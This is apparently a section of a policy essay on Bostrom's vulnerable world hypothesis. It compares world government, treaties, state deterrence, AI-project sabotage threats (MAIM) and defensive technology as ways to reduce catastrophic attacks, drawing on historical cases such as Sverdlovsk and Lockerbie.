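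Germany before September 11 is the closest real precedent, but an ambiguous one. The plotters benefited from a free country with good universities and relatively relaxed security, which is roughly what the premise predicts. Yet Germany was an ally of the United States and had not refused a request to stop them. The main problem was that nobody had recognized what the students in Hamburg were planning. American agencies did no better at home, even with two hijackers whose al-Qaeda links the CIA already knew about. A single authority over both countries could have overruled a reluctant government, but it would still have had to find the plotters.

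## Whether a centralized world reduces the risk from lone individuals

Centralization can protect against lone attackers only indirectly, because merging the world's countries would not by itself reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. A world authority might raise coverage by extending effective policing to countries that refuse it or can't provide it. It might raise the interception rate, if one police force caught more plotters than many separate forces do. It might also end the state programmes that develop weapons and train experts, so that fewer people would know how to make such weapons.

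### What full coverage is worth

Suppose that without policing there would be one successful attack a year, and that police stop 99 per cent of attempts wherever they operate. If 5 per cent of capable people live in countries with no effective policing, the expected number of attacks a year is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595

A world authority that extended the same policing to everybody would reduce the expected number of attacks per year from about 0.06 to 0.01. The risk of at least one attack in a given year would fall from 5.8 per cent to 1 per cent.

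On the same figures, the benefit would disappear if centralization made attempts about six times as common, or if it lowered the interception rate from 99 per cent to about 94 per cent. A combination of smaller changes could also cancel it, for example if attempts doubled and the interception rate fell to 97 per cent.

This margin depends on how many people live outside the system and on how good the police are there. In the table, a world authority intercepts 99 per cent of attempted attacks everywhere, so the expected number of attacks after centralization is always 0.01.

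| Before centralization | Expected attacks a year | Rise in attempts that cancels the gain | Interception rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coverage, no policing elsewhere | 0.208 | 21-fold | 79% |
| 95% coverage, no policing elsewhere | 0.0595 | 6-fold | 94% |
| 95% coverage, hold-outs stop half of attempts | 0.0345 | 3.5-fold | 96.6% |
| 95% coverage, hold-outs stop 90% of attempts | 0.0145 | 1.5-fold | 98.6% |
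| 99% coverage, no policing elsewhere | 0.0199 | 2-fold | 98% |

If the hold-outs are well-run democracies whose ordinary police stop nine attempts in ten, forcing them to join would prevent only about 30 per cent of the expected attacks. If attackers moved to these countries to escape surveillance, forcing them to join would prevent many more.

The quality of policing inside the system also matters. If police intercept 99.99 per cent of attempted attacks there, extending coverage from 95 per cent of people to everyone would cut the expected number of successful attacks about 500-fold. If they intercept 90 per cent, it would cut the number by only about 31 per cent. Centralization is therefore most valuable to a world that has already nearly perfected its policing, which no country has done.

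Legal power over every territory would not by itself give a world authority full coverage. If it took over today, it would inherit the parts of Somalia and Mali that their governments don't control. Menkhaus thinks rebuilding a collapsed state can take a decade or two. If police in the last 5 per cent of the world stopped only half of the attempts there during that time, the authority would achieve about half the expected gain.

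### One police force or many

Plotters can cross borders more easily than police can. A single world police force could follow a suspect across continents without asking a foreign government for help or worrying that its officials would leak the plan. It could also combine records that countries now keep to themselves.

But agencies of the same government don't always share what they know, as the CIA's failure to alert the FBI before September 11 showed. Bostrom himself warns that a world government might be more prone to "bureaucratic sclerosis" than national ones because it would be further from the people it governed.

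His point that even well-run states fail to prevent some murders also casts doubt on whether stronger government brings interception close to 100 per cent. Singapore is rich, closely policed and small, with no remote countryside, and it has one of the lowest murder rates, at roughly one or two per million people a year. If the whole world matched it, there would still be about 8,000 to 16,000 murders a year. Murder is unusually hard to intercept, since it may take only a few seconds and a kitchen knife, and police might do much better against somebody who needed months in a laboratory. But Singapore's low rate doesn't come from governing a large territory, so it gives no reason to expect a larger state to police better.

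Having several police forces can be an advantage. If a plot passes through two countries and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 per cent. A merged force would need a 99 per cent chance of stopping the plot to do as well, and if it misunderstood what a dangerous laboratory looked like, it would make the same mistake everywhere. This advantage doesn't apply to someone who does all the work in one country.

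A worldwide surveillance system would also need many trusted insiders. A Panopticon might employ 4 million officers, and by Bostrom's guess of one in a million, about four of them would belong to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Officers would have to learn something about how a weapon is made to recognize someone making it. Careful vetting would reduce this danger but not eliminate it. If the FBI was right, the anthrax letters were sent by an insider, a scientist at a US Army biodefense lab.

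### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The third channel, ending state weapons programmes, could greatly reduce the risk from biological weapons. If nine in ten of the people able to make such a weapon had learned how in these programmes, a world that never ran them would have 90 per cent fewer such people. That would reduce the expected number of attacks as much as policing that stopped nine in ten attempts, and it would not require surveillance.

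The largest known biological weapons programme belonged to the Soviet Union, which controlled its citizens more tightly than most countries ever have. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around new discoveries in biotechnology (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention banned such work, but the Soviet Union, and then Russia, broke the treaty for nearly two decades.

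*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The civilian sites worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002), the programme's capabilities far exceeded those of any other known programme.

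In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) settled the question by tracing where the victims had been. Most lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would be very unlikely to produce.

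According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody what had happened, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Officials also confiscated documents, though local doctors managed to keep some. Anthrax doesn't normally spread between people, so secrecy could not turn the leak into a pandemic, but the Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which does.

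Sverdlovsk shows that a state with great power over its citizens can create a danger that no lone individual of the time could have created, and then obstruct the response. It doesn't show that policing individuals is futile, because there was no malicious attacker. The danger also outlasted the Soviet Union, whose weapons scientists needed new employers after it collapsed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says analysts still worry about who might recruit them and about the security of Russia's collections of dangerous microbes.

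Supporters of centralization can reasonably answer that rivalry between states helped drive the Soviet germ warfare programme, and that a world state would have no foreign rivals. The weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on a history of the programme and interviewed some of its former leaders. They contend that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was still making one, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

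But Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme while the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued, so ending such a programme doesn't always require political unification. A world state might also find other reasons to keep dangerous pathogens, such as research on defences or fear of a rebellion. If it kept nuclear weapons as insurance against cheating, its rulers could make a similar case for biological ones.

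Outsiders were also essential to exposing the Soviet programme. After reports of the epidemic reached the West, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military site, Compound 19, as the National Security Archive describes. The full size of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. A world state might keep a secret programme hidden for much longer, because there would be no foreign intelligence agencies to watch it or foreign countries for its scientists to defect to.

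### The Ye Wenjie effect

Centralization could also change how many people want to attack. If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalizes part of the apocalyptic residual, a repressive world authority would create some of its own attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in *The Three-Body Problem*, and applies the term to both the repression by totalitarian governments and the ideologies they promote.

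In the novel, Red Guards beat Ye's father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, but the army later recruits her to a secret radio base because of her ability. When a message from another planet warns humans not to reply, she replies and invites the planet's inhabitants to invade. She is both a victim of the state and an insider, since it gave her a reason to despise humanity and the transmitter she uses to betray it.

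Ćirković describes two ways totalitarianism might have this effect. Some people accept an ideology that rejects ordinary values and come to revel in destruction. His example is the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!" Others become so disappointed with the world that they turn cynical, lose their empathy and end up hating everyone.

Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually strengthen surveillance to reduce the remaining risk from lone individuals, the surveillance becomes totalitarian, and this radicalizes more people, which then seems to justify still more surveillance. But this makes the world more dangerous only if attempts grow faster than the police get better at stopping them. Raising the interception rate from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the share of attempts that get through to a tenth of what it was, so it would backfire only if it made attempts more than ten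 times as common. Ćirković doesn't estimate how much surveillance would increase attempts.

Bostrom expects little benefit from halving the apocalyptic residual, and for the same reason, doubling it would seldom determine whether civilization survived. A modest Ye Wenjie effect is therefore less worrying, but centralization is also less beneficial. If the number of attackers needed to destroy civilization could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, cutting attacks to a sixth would change the outcome in only about 13 to 26 per cent of cases.

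Real examples don't clearly support the effect. Aum Shinrikyo formed in democratic Japan, and the anthrax letters apparently came from an American. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who reached the same conclusion through radical environmentalism. Totalitarian and free states can both produce such people, and nobody has counted how many come from each.

Ćirković accepts that in an unlucky enough world, something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary, but he would first try to reduce the residual by limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged. He suggests this might be easier than it sounds, because somebody who turned against a totalitarian regime probably had moral reasons for doing so. That is a hopeful guess, and he says it needs further research.

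### Repression and ordinary terrorism

Too few people have tried to end civilization to allow a comparison between countries, so the closest evidence concerns ordinary terrorism. In *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism*, Walsh and Piazza (2010) scored governments from 0 to 8 on how far they refrained from political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and extrajudicial killings. They compared these scores with the number of attacks in each country, using one data set for 1981 to 2003 and another for 1998 to 2004 that included domestic as well as transnational attacks.

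Countries whose governments respected these rights had fewer attacks in every version of the analysis. For a country with the worst possible score, a one-point improvement was associated with 17 to 40 per cent fewer attacks, depending on the data. A rough calculation from the coefficients implies that a country that fell from the best score to the worst would have between 2.5 and 9 times as many attacks. The figure for domestic and transnational attacks together is about six, which happens to match the break-even point in the worked comparison. If these results carried over to catastrophic attacks, a world authority as brutal as the worst governments could lose everything it gained from full coverage.

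Walsh and Piazza suggest that abuse might have this effect because it angers the communities that terrorists claim to represent, which brings in recruits and discourages informants from going to the police. They add that it causes political fights at home and makes foreign governments less willing to help. Losing foreign help would not matter to a world state, but abuse could still increase the number of attempts and, by discouraging informants, reduce the share that the state intercepts.

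The finding concerns brutality more than surveillance. Walsh and Piazza also tested an index of freedom of the press, assembly, movement and religion, and found that it had no significant effect on terrorism. A Panopticon that watched everyone without torturing anyone might therefore do little to increase terrorism, but it is unclear whether a government with that much power would avoid brutality.

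Attacks might also cause repression, in which case the figures would exaggerate the effect of abuse. Walsh and Piazza compared attacks with the previous year's rights record to reduce this problem, but after testing dozens of possibilities, they found no statistical method that fully separated the two effects. Their earlier study, *Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (2009), found that repeated attacks led governments to carry out more killings and disappearances, but not more torture or political imprisonment. Walsh and Piazza later described the increases as very small. Reverse causation therefore probably explains some but not most of the pattern.

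### Why strict autocracies have few attacks

*Regime Types and Terrorism* (Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler, 2017), a study of 159 countries from 1970 to 2012, found that terrorism is lowest in the most autocratic and most democratic countries and highest in those that mix features of both. On a scale from 0 for complete autocracy to 1 for complete democracy, it peaks at about 0.6. Pakistan, which is near the peak, averaged 41 transnational attacks per five-year period, compared with about 10 in democratic Belgium and 2 in autocratic Myanmar. The pattern has exceptions, such as the United States, which averaged 29.

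They attribute the curve to opposing forces. Freedom makes attacks easier to organize, but democracy also gives people peaceful ways to pursue their grievances and gives governments a strong reason to protect lives. Strict autocracies leave grievances unresolved but suppress any attempt to organize. Mixed governments allow some freedom to organize without resolving the grievances, which leaves them the most exposed to attack. This is a problem for any gradual route to a world state, because the authority might spend decades with enough power to anger people but not enough to stop them from organizing attacks.

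The low count in strict autocracies seems to contradict the Ye Wenjie effect. *Autocracies and Terrorism* (Wilson and Piazza 2013) also finds that single-party states, the type of government in Ye Wenjie's China, had less terrorism than either military dictatorships or democracies between 1970 and 2006. Wilson and Piazza attribute this to the party's ability to win over opponents as well as coerce them. However, *Fighting Terrorism* reports that in nearly two decades of later data, reasonably good democracies suffered fewer attacks and deaths than other governments. The earlier period includes the years when left-wing groups were most active in Western democracies, which may account for much of the difference between the two findings.

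Autocracies may also conceal some terrorist attacks. The Soviet government blamed an anthrax leak on bad meat for a decade, so a similar government could presumably hide a bombing in a provincial town. Walsh and Piazza found little sign that press freedom distorted their results, so hidden attacks probably don't explain the whole pattern.

Even if the counts are accurate, a low number of attacks doesn't necessarily mean that few people want to attack. In Gaibulloev and colleagues' account, people in a strict autocracy still have grievances but can't organize. If one person could make a devastating weapon alone, organizing would matter much less, and those grievances might become more dangerous. An autocracy's success against conventional terrorist groups is therefore a poor guide to how well it would prevent attacks with such a weapon, unless it could watch individuals as effectively as it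 breaks up groups.

The evidence on repression has a similar weakness. Most terrorists depend on supporters who share their cause, whereas someone who wants to kill everyone may not need any. Torture could greatly increase the number of people willing to bomb a police station without increasing the number willing to release a pandemic, or it could have a larger effect on the number willing to release a pandemic. The studies give good reason to avoid brutality, but they don't show whether a world authority would multiply the number of catastrophic attempts by one, six or twenty.

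### When separate states could do as well

Separate governments with the same rules and equally good police would achieve the same coverage as a world authority. They might do nearly as well even without complete agreement. If a treaty raised coverage from 95 to 99 per cent, the expected number of attacks would fall from 0.0595 to 0.0199 a year. A world authority that reached everybody but doubled the number of attempts would do no better, with 0.02 attacks a year. This comparison leaves out all the other drawbacks of a world authority, including the danger of permanent tyranny.

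A treaty is most promising when the capable people or the equipment they need are concentrated in a few countries. If 40 countries contained 99 per cent of the people able to make a weapon, an agreement among those 40 could achieve most of what a worldwide system would, provided few attackers moved elsewhere. Harmonized rules are also a better choice when the countries that refuse to join already have competent police, or when even the best police miss a large share of attempts.

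A central authority has an advantage in a narrower set of cases. A single successful attack would have to be catastrophic, police would have to stop nearly every attempt where they operated, and some government would have to refuse to cooperate whatever it was offered. The authority would also have to police that government's territory effectively without causing enough resentment to cancel the benefit. The "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario could meet the first condition. Whether it met the others would depend on how visible preparations for an attack were and on how the authority came to power.

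Uniform rules also need inspectors to check compliance. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons for all its members but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then violated it. A world authority would not automatically solve this problem, because its own laboratories would also need inspectors it could not overrule.

Separate states have sometimes agreed to give each other access to their laboratories. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to secure former weapons facilities and employ their scientists on peaceful research. The Congressional Research Service reports that American participants came to think the personal and institutional ties they formed could do a lot to stop weapons expertise from spreading. But Russia let the main agreement for this cooperation lapse in 2013, which a province of a world state would not have been free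 to do.

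## Deterrence and making states answerable for their territory

A government that rejects a treaty may still fear how other countries will respond to an attack launched from its territory. This suggests a middle course between fragmentation and world government, in which states stay independent but other countries hold them responsible for harm that spreads from their territory. This approach relies mainly on deterring governments, which have much more to lose than the people Bostrom worries about most.

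### Attackers, accomplices and suppliers

Bostrom supports raising attackers' chance of getting caught, but even certain punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual. It could deter other people who might attack if they thought they would escape punishment. Suppose there would be one successful attack a year without policing or penalties, and that the fear of punishment would stop nine in ten of the people responsible. Police would then have to stop 99.9 per cent of the remaining attempts to keep the risk over a century near 1 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent of attempts without deterrence.

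Deterrence could do more against groups. In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, an attack requires five people working for a year. Suppose the plot needs all five, the leader cannot be deterred, and each of the other four independently has a 30 per cent chance of quitting or informing out of fear. Only about 24 per cent of such plots would survive. Suppliers are even easier to deter, since a company that sells laboratory equipment wants to stay in business. Deterring accomplices and suppliers does not help against someone who can work alone with ordinary materials.

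Terrorist leaders often have more to lose than their followers. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) notes that a suicide bomber may not fear retaliation, but the group's leaders would presumably want to survive and protect its reputation. The exceptions are millenarian groups, which believe that a cataclysm will transform society. Some of them seek retaliation because they hope to start a wider war. The National Academies also judge that groups without state sponsors are harder to deter but less likely to obtain nuclear material. If weapons were cheap, these groups would be as likely as sponsored ones to obtain them, and would still be harder to deter.

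### Attribution, demand and penalty

Holding a state answerable for an attack from its territory takes three steps. The victim traces the attack to the country, a step called attribution. It then demands action from the country's government, such as arresting the attackers. If the government refuses, the victim and its allies impose sanctions or use force.

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans in 1991. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, and Libya handed over the suspects in 1999. The pressure worked, but it took seven years, which would be far too slow if the attackers could strike again within weeks.

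Governments can also demand that a state deal with criminals in its territory who don't work for it. In May 2021, hackers forced the shutdown of a pipeline that carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the hackers because they were in Russia. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang, and an American official said that one of them was responsible for the pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation collapsed.

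The law behind such demands is old but limited. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not *knowingly* allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A state that declines to watch its citizens closely will often not know what they are doing, so it would be hard to hold liable under this rule.

In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006), the former American diplomat Robert Gallucci argued that traditional deterrence doesn't work against terrorists bent on nuclear catastrophe, and that preventive war is risky and often impractical. He recommended "expanded deterrence", in which the United States would threaten to retaliate against states that gave terrorists nuclear weapons or material, or inadvertently leaked them. A paper from the Hoover Institution makes a similar case for penalizing "willful inaction"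 in the face of catastrophic threats.

The threat of punishment gives governments a reason to guard their stockpiles, but it also gives them a reason to hide a theft, even though a prompt warning could help others recover the material. Leniency for governments that report thefts quickly would reduce this problem. The threat is also hard to believe when the negligent state can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

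Expanded deterrence suits nuclear weapons because a state would have to be the source of the weapon or its material, as Litwak points out in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*. With easy nukes or a pathogen made from ordered DNA, the state might be only the place where the attacker lived. Punishing it for the attack alone would then often mean punishing it for bad luck. Suppose that 95 per cent of capable people live in countries that stop 99 per cent of attempts, and the rest live in countries that stop 90 per cent. About two thirds of successful attacks would come from the countries that stop 99 per cent, because so many more capable people live there. A fair system would therefore have to judge how carefully a state had acted, which requires an agreed standard and some way to inspect.

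### Would anyone know who did it?

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tested whether a government could sponsor a nuclear attack and remain anonymous. Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they used conventional attacks. Their data set covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

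Investigators traced deadlier attacks to a perpetrator more often. They traced 40 per cent of attacks that killed at most four people and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). They traced 36 of the 37 attacks (97 per cent) that killed ten or more people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

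These rates matter because a sponsor gains only if it stays hidden. If the chance of exposure is 40 per cent, the gamble is worth taking when the gain from success exceeds two thirds of the loss from getting caught. At 73 per cent, the gain has to be more than 2.7 times the loss, and at 97 per cent, more than 32 times. If getting caught means the destruction of the sponsor's own government, few gains could be worth several times that loss.

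Once investigators have traced a nuclear attack to a terrorist group, they must still identify the group's state sponsor. Lieber and Press argue that this would be easy, because a government would trust a nuclear attack only to a group it had worked with for years. Few countries sponsor terrorists, most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors, and by Lieber and Press's count only Pakistan both sponsored terrorism and had enough fissile material for a bomb. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that attribution has mostly come from intercepted calls, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies, rather than from forensic analysis of the weapon.

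A reader of their blog post *The Sham of All Fears* (2013) asked whether a government could blame a rogue unit, noting that Pakistan had suffered little retribution over its links to al-Qaeda. Press replied that no sane leader would risk his country on the hope that his enemies would show mercy after tracing the bomb to him. His reply is persuasive if the government planned the attack, but a unit might really act without permission.

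The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that governments are very unlikely to hand over a bomb but considers theft of material a more realistic danger. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a crude bomb needs a tiny fraction of that. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, objects that the material might come from an individual, such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan pardoned him in 2004, and other countries did not seriously punish Pakistan for what he did.

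### Pathogens and computer attacks

The link between deaths and attribution may not hold for diseases, because investigators first have to recognize that an attack took place. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials initially blamed food handlers. They learned of the attack about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his own aides.

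A contagious disease also spreads away from its source before doctors notice it. Five years after COVID-19 appeared, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. A World Health Organization expert group reported in 2025 that China had not supplied the data the group needed. The pandemic shows that even after millions of deaths, investigators may be unable to establish where a disease came from if the host government controls the evidence. It doesn't test how well they can find a culprit, because nobody has shown that it was an attack. But if an attack left similar doubt about its source, the victim would have to decide whether to punish a country on suspicion.

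Investigators have often traced major computer attacks to states. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 damaged computers in about 150 countries, and the United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea later that year. This attribution was slower and less certain than a threat of immediate retaliation would require. Attackers can also plant misleading clues, as Russian hackers did when they made their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) notes that AI-assisted attacks are harder to attribute. An open-weight model leaves no customer account for police to trace, and the style of the code may reveal the model rather than its user.

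Deterring governments therefore works best for nuclear weapons and worst for biological ones, where a single undetected attacker could do the most damage.

### What the Security Council already requires

Two UN resolutions require every state to prevent terrorism from its territory. The Security Council adopted both under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so they bind even states that never agreed to them.

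Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, requires states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, control their borders and deny safe haven to anyone who plans or supports attacks. It also set up a committee to monitor compliance. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, bars states from helping non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw attempts by these groups to acquire them, to account for and secure dangerous materials, and to control their export.

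Every UN member had sent a first report under resolution 1373 by 2003, and 185 of the 193 members had done so under resolution 1540 by 2022. These reports describe a state's laws but don't show whether police enforce them. Pakistan filed reports under resolution 1373 while Osama bin Laden was living near its main military academy. Reviews of resolution 1540 have found larger gaps in controls on biological materials than on nuclear ones, although the vulnerable world argument is more concerned with biological materials. Neither resolution's committee can impose penalties, and neither can send inspectors without the state's consent.

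Resolution 1373 also does not define terrorism, so governments could use it to justify laws against peaceful opponents. The cross-country evidence suggests that repression increases the number of attacks, so such laws could lead to more of the terrorism that the resolution was meant to prevent.

Financial pressure has sometimes been more effective. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, placed Pakistan on its "grey list" in 2018. Listing can discourage foreign banks and investors. Pakistan remained a sovereign state but tightened its laws in response, and in 2020 it convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. The Task Force removed Pakistan from the list in 2022.

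A democracy could reject mass surveillance and still fully comply with both resolutions. They require it to guard pathogens and prosecute plotters, but not to watch everybody or to stop any particular share of plots. The resolutions therefore do little about well-run states that refuse mass surveillance, which Bostrom calls "delinquent" states.

### Acting inside another country

A country's criminal law also tends to apply only within its borders. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU virus spread from the Philippines and infected millions of computers around the world. Investigators soon found a suspect, but the Philippines had no law against what he had done. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he could not be extradited for something that was legal at home. The country passed a law within weeks, too late to apply to him.

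In *The Future of Violence* (2015), the legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argue that technology lets individuals attack people almost anywhere, while a government's power to investigate and arrest is still mostly territorial. They look for answers in closer cooperation between states, wider legal jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad and stronger duties on states to police their own territory, rather than in a world government. These measures would have helped with the Philippines, which was willing to cooperate, but they leave open what should happen when a government refuses.

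Some governments accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state that has suffered or imminently faces an armed attack by a group abroad may use force against that group without the host state's consent if the host is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Supporters of the doctrine say this right would be meaningless if attackers could escape it by crossing a border. Opponents reply that the Charter doesn't mention the doctrine, that bombing a group in another country also violates that country's sovereignty, and that the attacking state gets to judge whether the host has done enough. Only a minority of states have expressly endorsed the doctrine, and others,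 including Mexico and Brazil, have objected to it.

Even on the broadest reading, the doctrine permits force only against an identified attacker. It would not authorize an invasion to install cameras in a country from which nobody had yet attacked. It is also of little use against an unknown person in a rented room, because a state cannot strike someone it has not found.

### Deterrence between armed states

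State-level vulnerabilities involve governments, so punishment is more promising there. In the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) writes down the condition for a first strike to break even. Let π be the chance that it disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. The gain from victory must then be at least

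V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 12. That threshold rises to 102 at a 50 per cent chance and 910 at 10 per cent. Weapons that can survive an attack keep the chance of success (π) low, so neither side gains by striking first, whereas one side might in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario.

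Protecting weapons from attack can create its own dangers. Bostrom notes that keeping bombers constantly airborne was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Enough missiles in hardened silos might ensure that one side could retaliate, but also enable it to disarm the other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this kind of deterrence would fail in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks. The winner would dominate the loser completely if it kept control of its system, leaving the loser unable to retaliate, but if it lost control, both sides would suffer the resulting disaster.

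### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which rivals would carry out before the race ended. If one state appeared close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the system. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to win the race alone.

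The proposal does not cover terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues would stop mainly by denying them dangerous capabilities. Between states, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, it can work only if each side is able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. If spies noticed 80 per cent of dangerous projects in time and sabotage stopped 80 per cent of those, 36 per cent of all projects would still go ahead. A government might well accept those odds for a chance at lasting dominance.

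Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A better training method, for example, might not show up in satellite images as a missile silo does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has value because it would slow both sides, but warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Security that protects models from theft would thus also weaken the milder threats. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

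Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely whatever anyone recommends, and that the aim should be to make them stable. History partly supports their case. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, later destroyed Iranian centrifuges. But Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme, and Iran replaced its centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran could threaten its attacker with nuclear retaliation, whereas the United States and China can threaten each other with it.

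The states would also need to agree on what would trigger sabotage, and interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest this would be hard. The researchers disagreed about whether "red lines" for AI that does AI research would be effective, and even supporters saw difficulties. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. Ordinary software tools also already contribute a little to AI's self-improvement, which makes a trigger harder to define. States could end up attacking harmless projects if the trigger is vague, but a developer could stay just within a precise limit and still become dangerous.

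### Who can hold whom to account

Cold War deterrence assumed there was no authority above states. Morgan, in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, suggests that a legal framework with serious, coordinated duties for every state begins to change this. States have unequal power to enforce these duties, even though the duties are the same for all. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves, and few governments would bomb a group inside a nuclear-armed country without its consent. MAIM would similarly give a say only to states able to carry out sabotage.

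Making a weak state answerable for its territory can therefore amount to centralizing power in the strongest states. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which requires only a power able to impose safeguards in an emergency. But powerful states can still refuse those safeguards, and they contain many of the world's biologists, laboratories and data centres. An arrangement that could compel Somalia but not the United States, China or Russia would leave a large share of capable people outside its reach.

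How much independence a state keeps depends on what other states hold it responsible for. If it must guard dangerous materials, investigate credible warnings and help catch attackers, it can do so in its own way and keep its privacy laws. If other states demand that fewer than one attempted attack in 10,000 succeed, and only constant surveillance can achieve that, they have in effect chosen its police system. They would also have to enforce the demand before any attack, because punishing the state after a pandemic had killed billions would be too late.

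## Defensive technology and targeted controls

Surveillance and deterrence depend on finding attackers before or after they act, but a defence that makes attacks fail works without finding them. In the model of many capable people, such a defence lowers *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody stops it. A defence that defeats 99.99 per cent of attempts is as effective as police who stop 99.99 per cent of them, and it works even against attackers in countries that refuse to conduct surveillance.

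Defence also reduces the harm a country can do to others by refusing to cooperate. One country that refuses to police dangerous technology can expose all the others, but if those others have protected themselves with cleaner air or repaired software, its inaction mostly endangers its own people. Other countries then have much less reason to override its choice.

### Protection first

Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, a defence is most useful if it arrives before the weapon. He would discourage work on laser isotope separation, a cheaper way to enrich uranium, and encourage better disease monitoring and air filters. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could help if it would pose a risk every month until a defence exists.

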